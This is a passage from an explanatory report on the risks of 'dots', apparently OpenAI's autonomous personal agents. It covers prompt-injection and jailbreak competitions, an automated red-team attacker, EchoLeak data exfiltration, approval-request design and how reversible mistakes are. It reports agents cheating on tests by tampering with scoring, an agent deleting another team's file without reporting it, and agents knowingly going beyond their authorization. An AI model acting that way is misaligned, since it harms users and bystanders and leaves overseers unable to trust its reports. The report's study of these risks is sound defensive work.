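Real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores one trick will probably ignore a near copy of it, and an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than these odds suggest. The score also measures how a model responds to test attacks, not how a complete dot handles ordinary mail. Even if a dot follows a hidden instruction, the action check or a missing permission may still prevent harm. So users can't work out from the figure how likely their own dot is to leak something, but it does show that the model's resistance isn't a guarantee.

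People who attack AI models for prizes have found some models much easier to break than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specializes in them, includes a competition from November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest success rate, at 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 11.4%. Gray Swan's competitions collect both prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. The rates therefore don't show how often hidden instructions in email would succeed, but they suggest that OpenAI's work on resistance has been effective.

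Part of that work is an AI model that attacks OpenAI's own models, so that OpenAI can fix their weaknesses before releasing them widely. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the attacker learned to find weaknesses through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI says it needed a stronger attacker because its latest models already scored at the top of commonly used tests, so those tests no longer revealed much. This is a serious reply to the objection because an automated attacker can try far more tricks than a human team, though OpenAI can fix only the weaknesses it knows about.

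An attack may succeed without the user getting a chance to refuse. Cross gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for workplace email and documents. Hidden instructions could use the flaw to extract data without the user doing anything. A connected dot has similar access to private material. Asking for approval more often wouldn't stop such an attack unless the system detected that it was about to send data out.

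#### Mistakes without an attacker

A dot can also cross a limit when it is just trying to finish its task. Gray Swan's reward hacking test measures one form of this, in which an agent cheats by taking a shortcut that appears to complete the job. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

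In results published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

It is unconfirmed whether dots use GPT-6.2 Astra. They ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra at launch, so the 0.8% rate may not apply to them. A dot also has tools and checks that a model in Gray Swan's test may lack. If the rate did apply, a dot that completed ten jobs a day would cheat about once every 12 or 13 days. The rate for everyday errands is probably lower, because a test of cheating is likely to offer more tempting shortcuts than a search for a cheaper internet plan.

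In one test case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A dot asked to make room in a family's cloud storage could delete a brother's videos in the same way. Because the user did ask it to delete things, a rule such as "Ask before doing anything I haven't requested" might not prevent the mistake. To recognize the problem, the dot has to work out that the files belong to someone else. A better instruction would be "List the largest files and who added them, and let me choose."

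The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states the worry behind such tests. A dot may handle both minor and serious tasks, such as tidying a photo folder and rearranging a hospital appointment. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) both found that agents sometimes knowingly go beyond what anyone authorized. The second reports tests that AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran with some safeguards off.

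The recognition is still useful. In Gray Swan's figures, the best current models respect boundaries in the great majority of runs, much more often than the worst ones do. But recognition is still probabilistic, so a dot may occasionally do something that a user's rule says it must never do.

### Deciding on approval requests

Making the dot ask about nearly everything would defeat its purpose, even though it is the obvious remedy for imperfect recognition. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, describes the real value of a dot as delivering finished work before the user thinks to ask for it. A dot that needs an answer before each step can't do this, and the user may find it quicker to do the job alone.

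Delegating to a dot can make sense even if it makes mistakes. Many people never check their internet bill, and they miss refunds because they don't have an hour to make the claim. Without a dot, usually nobody would do these jobs for them. Someone looking after a sick parent may reasonably accept an occasional clumsy email if they no longer have to remember every appointment.

Too many requests can also make oversight worse. Suppose a dot asks for approval 40 times a day and 1 request in 200 is a mistake. If the user spends a minute on each request, reviewing them takes 40 minutes a day and catches one mistake every five days on average. A user who approves everything without reading will be right 199 times out of 200, so they have little reason to start reading the requests.

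If the system removes 36 of the 40 daily requests but keeps every mistaken one, the user sees 20 requests for each mistake instead of 200 and can look at each one properly. Fewer requests can therefore mean more oversight, provided the system removes the right ones. If it removes a mistaken request, the user never gets a chance to refuse it. Delegation makes it more important that the system recognizes which requests matter, because the same software decides what to do and which requests to leave out.

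These figures are only an illustration. There are no confirmed figures for how often dot users refuse a request or how long they look at one before deciding. OpenAI's claim that approvals keep users in control therefore assumes that people read requests as carefully as they should. The opposite claim, that everyone soon approves by reflex, is also untested for dots.

#### What the user needs to see

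Attention helps only if the request contains the right facts. Compare two requests about the same email:

> May I send the school the form it asked for?

> May I email the attached medical form to office@lakeside-school.example? It includes your daughter's diagnosis and your insurance number. The school's earlier emails came from a different address.

If a fake email has misled the dot, it may believe the sender is the school and say so in the first request, and a careful parent would still approve. The second request gives the parent the information they need to notice the problem. It is unconfirmed whether dots show the full message, every recipient and all attachments in each request, so a user can ask for them in a Custom Rule.

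Even a detailed request comes from the dot, whose judgment the user is supposed to be checking. For an important action, the user should look at the original source, such as the school's earlier email or the shop's page. OpenAI has built such checks into some features. 1Password shows the website's address with a sign-in request, and Wallet shows the total before a purchase. The address and the total don't depend on how the dot describes its plan, so they protect the user better than a well-written summary does.

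Agent mode once had a stronger form of supervision for certain sites, a "watch mode" that, according to OpenAI, required the user to supervise while the agent worked. That was practical for a product people used for one job at a time, but not for a dot that works at 3 a.m., and whether dots have anything similar is unconfirmed. OpenAI has in effect moved much of the supervision from watching to answering requests. This makes it harder for the user to notice a mistake that the agent has missed, such as the wrong child's name on a form, because a user who waits for requests sees only the moments when the dot sends one.

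OpenAI says it saves approval requests for actions that matter, such as a payment or, as Xcelcor reports, a booking. This is a sensible use of the user's attention. It works best when the important action is easy to identify, as with a payment, and less well with an email, where one sentence can turn a routine reply into a promise.

A user who gets too many requests can try a rule like this:

> Hold any requests that can wait, and send them to me together at 6 p.m. Put actions I can't undo at the top, each as a separate request. For messages, show me the full text and every recipient.

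Collecting requests lets the user choose a quiet time to read them. It also tempts the user to approve the whole list at once, so the rule keeps irreversible actions separate. If the user always approves one kind of request after reading it, such as confirming school events in the family calendar, they can allow that kind in advance and focus on the others. It is better to decide this after reviewing a week of requests than while answering a single request.

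### Finding and correcting mistakes afterwards

Weaknesses in the earlier safeguards matter much less when mistakes are easy to correct. For many tasks, the right approach is to let the dot work freely and repair the occasional error, but what the user can repair depends on the action.

| Mistake | How the user may discover it | What they can do | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event on the wrong day | The calendar | Move it | A visit someone has already missed |
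| A deleted family file | Someone looks for it | Restore it, if the service still has a copy | Work that depended on the file in the meantime |
| An email to the wrong person | The sent folder or a reply | Apologize and ask the recipient to delete it | What the recipient has read |
| A wrong purchase | The order confirmation | Cancel, return or dispute it | Fees, and goods the shop won't take back |
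| A diagnosis typed into a search engine | Perhaps the record of the dot's work | Delete the search history, if there is one | The disclosure itself |

Files and calendar entries are usually the easiest to correct because the service keeps the earlier version or the user can recreate it. The user may recover a payment, but only with the shop's cooperation or a valid dispute, and a wrong purchase is harder to contest if they approved it. Once a message or a private fact has reached another person, the user can only limit the consequences.

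The user also has to notice a mistake in time to undo it. If a shop allows cancellations for 24 hours and the dot places an order at a random time, a user who checks the Activity view once a week has only a 1 in 7 chance of seeing the order before that period ends. An order confirmation email should alert them sooner, unless the dot has filed it away. Weekly checks are enough for files that stay in the trash for a month, but the user needs to hear about orders and messages the same day, and can ask the dot to arrange this.

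#### How often are mistakes irreversible?

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives a rough answer for AI agents in general. The project collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and used an AI classifier to label them and rate the harm.

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible, with no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
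| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe, meaning irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

Nearly four in five reports describe little or no lasting damage, which supports OpenAI's view that users can correct most mistakes. The table can't show how often agents make mistakes, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. No one has verified the reports either. They may overstate the share of severe failures, because people may post dramatic failures more readily than dull ones, or understate it, because people can't post about harm they never discovered.

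The published reports come from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and the discussion forums Hacker News and LessWrong, where many users are programmers. Programmers often keep every earlier version of their work and can restore one after an agent damages it. A household can't restore its relationship with a landlord, school or employer that way. Only 73 of the reports, or 2%, concern unauthorized communication. Agents could rarely send messages they shouldn't, or the figure may be low because few coding agents have access to email. I expect the irreversible share to be higher for a dot that writes to people all day than for an agent that edits code.

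#### What the user can find out

Users can correct only the mistakes they discover. According to OpenAI, agent mode saved screenshots of the pages it visited in the conversation history until the user deleted them. A screenshot shows what was on the page even if the agent later misreports it. It is unconfirmed whether the Activity view keeps screenshots of a dot's work. If it lists only the steps, the user may learn that the dot filled in a form but not what it wrote there.

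Employers had an even less complete record of what agent mode did. OpenAI's compliance logs included conversations that involved the agent but left out its individual actions, such as its requests to apps and its use of the virtual computer. If the same is true of dots, a company investigating a leak could read what an employee asked for but not reconstruct what the dot did. An administrator should find out from OpenAI whether the logs include dots' actions before letting dots handle customer records.

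The dot's own report is a weak substitute. In Gray Swan's storage example, the agent deleted the file and reported nothing, so a person who relied on its report would have learned of the loss from the other team. Checking the connected services helps the user spot changes and messages but does little to reveal disclosures.

Once the user notices a problem, they can stop further work quickly. According to Xcelcor, they open the dot's profile, select the more options menu (•••) and choose Pause. OpenAI's claim of user control is therefore strongest for mistakes that unfold slowly. If the dot sends a school badly worded replies over a week, the user may catch the second and prevent the next ten. Pausing can't prevent a one-off mistake that the user notices only afterwards, such as an email sent with the wrong attachment.

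A dot's mistake may harm other people, who have none of these controls. Privacy International asked what happens to the data of a user's family or employer, and the question also applies to dots. If the father's dot puts his daughter's diagnosis into a search, he may find the search in the dot's record. His daughter can't open the Activity view or pause the dot, and she may never learn about the search.
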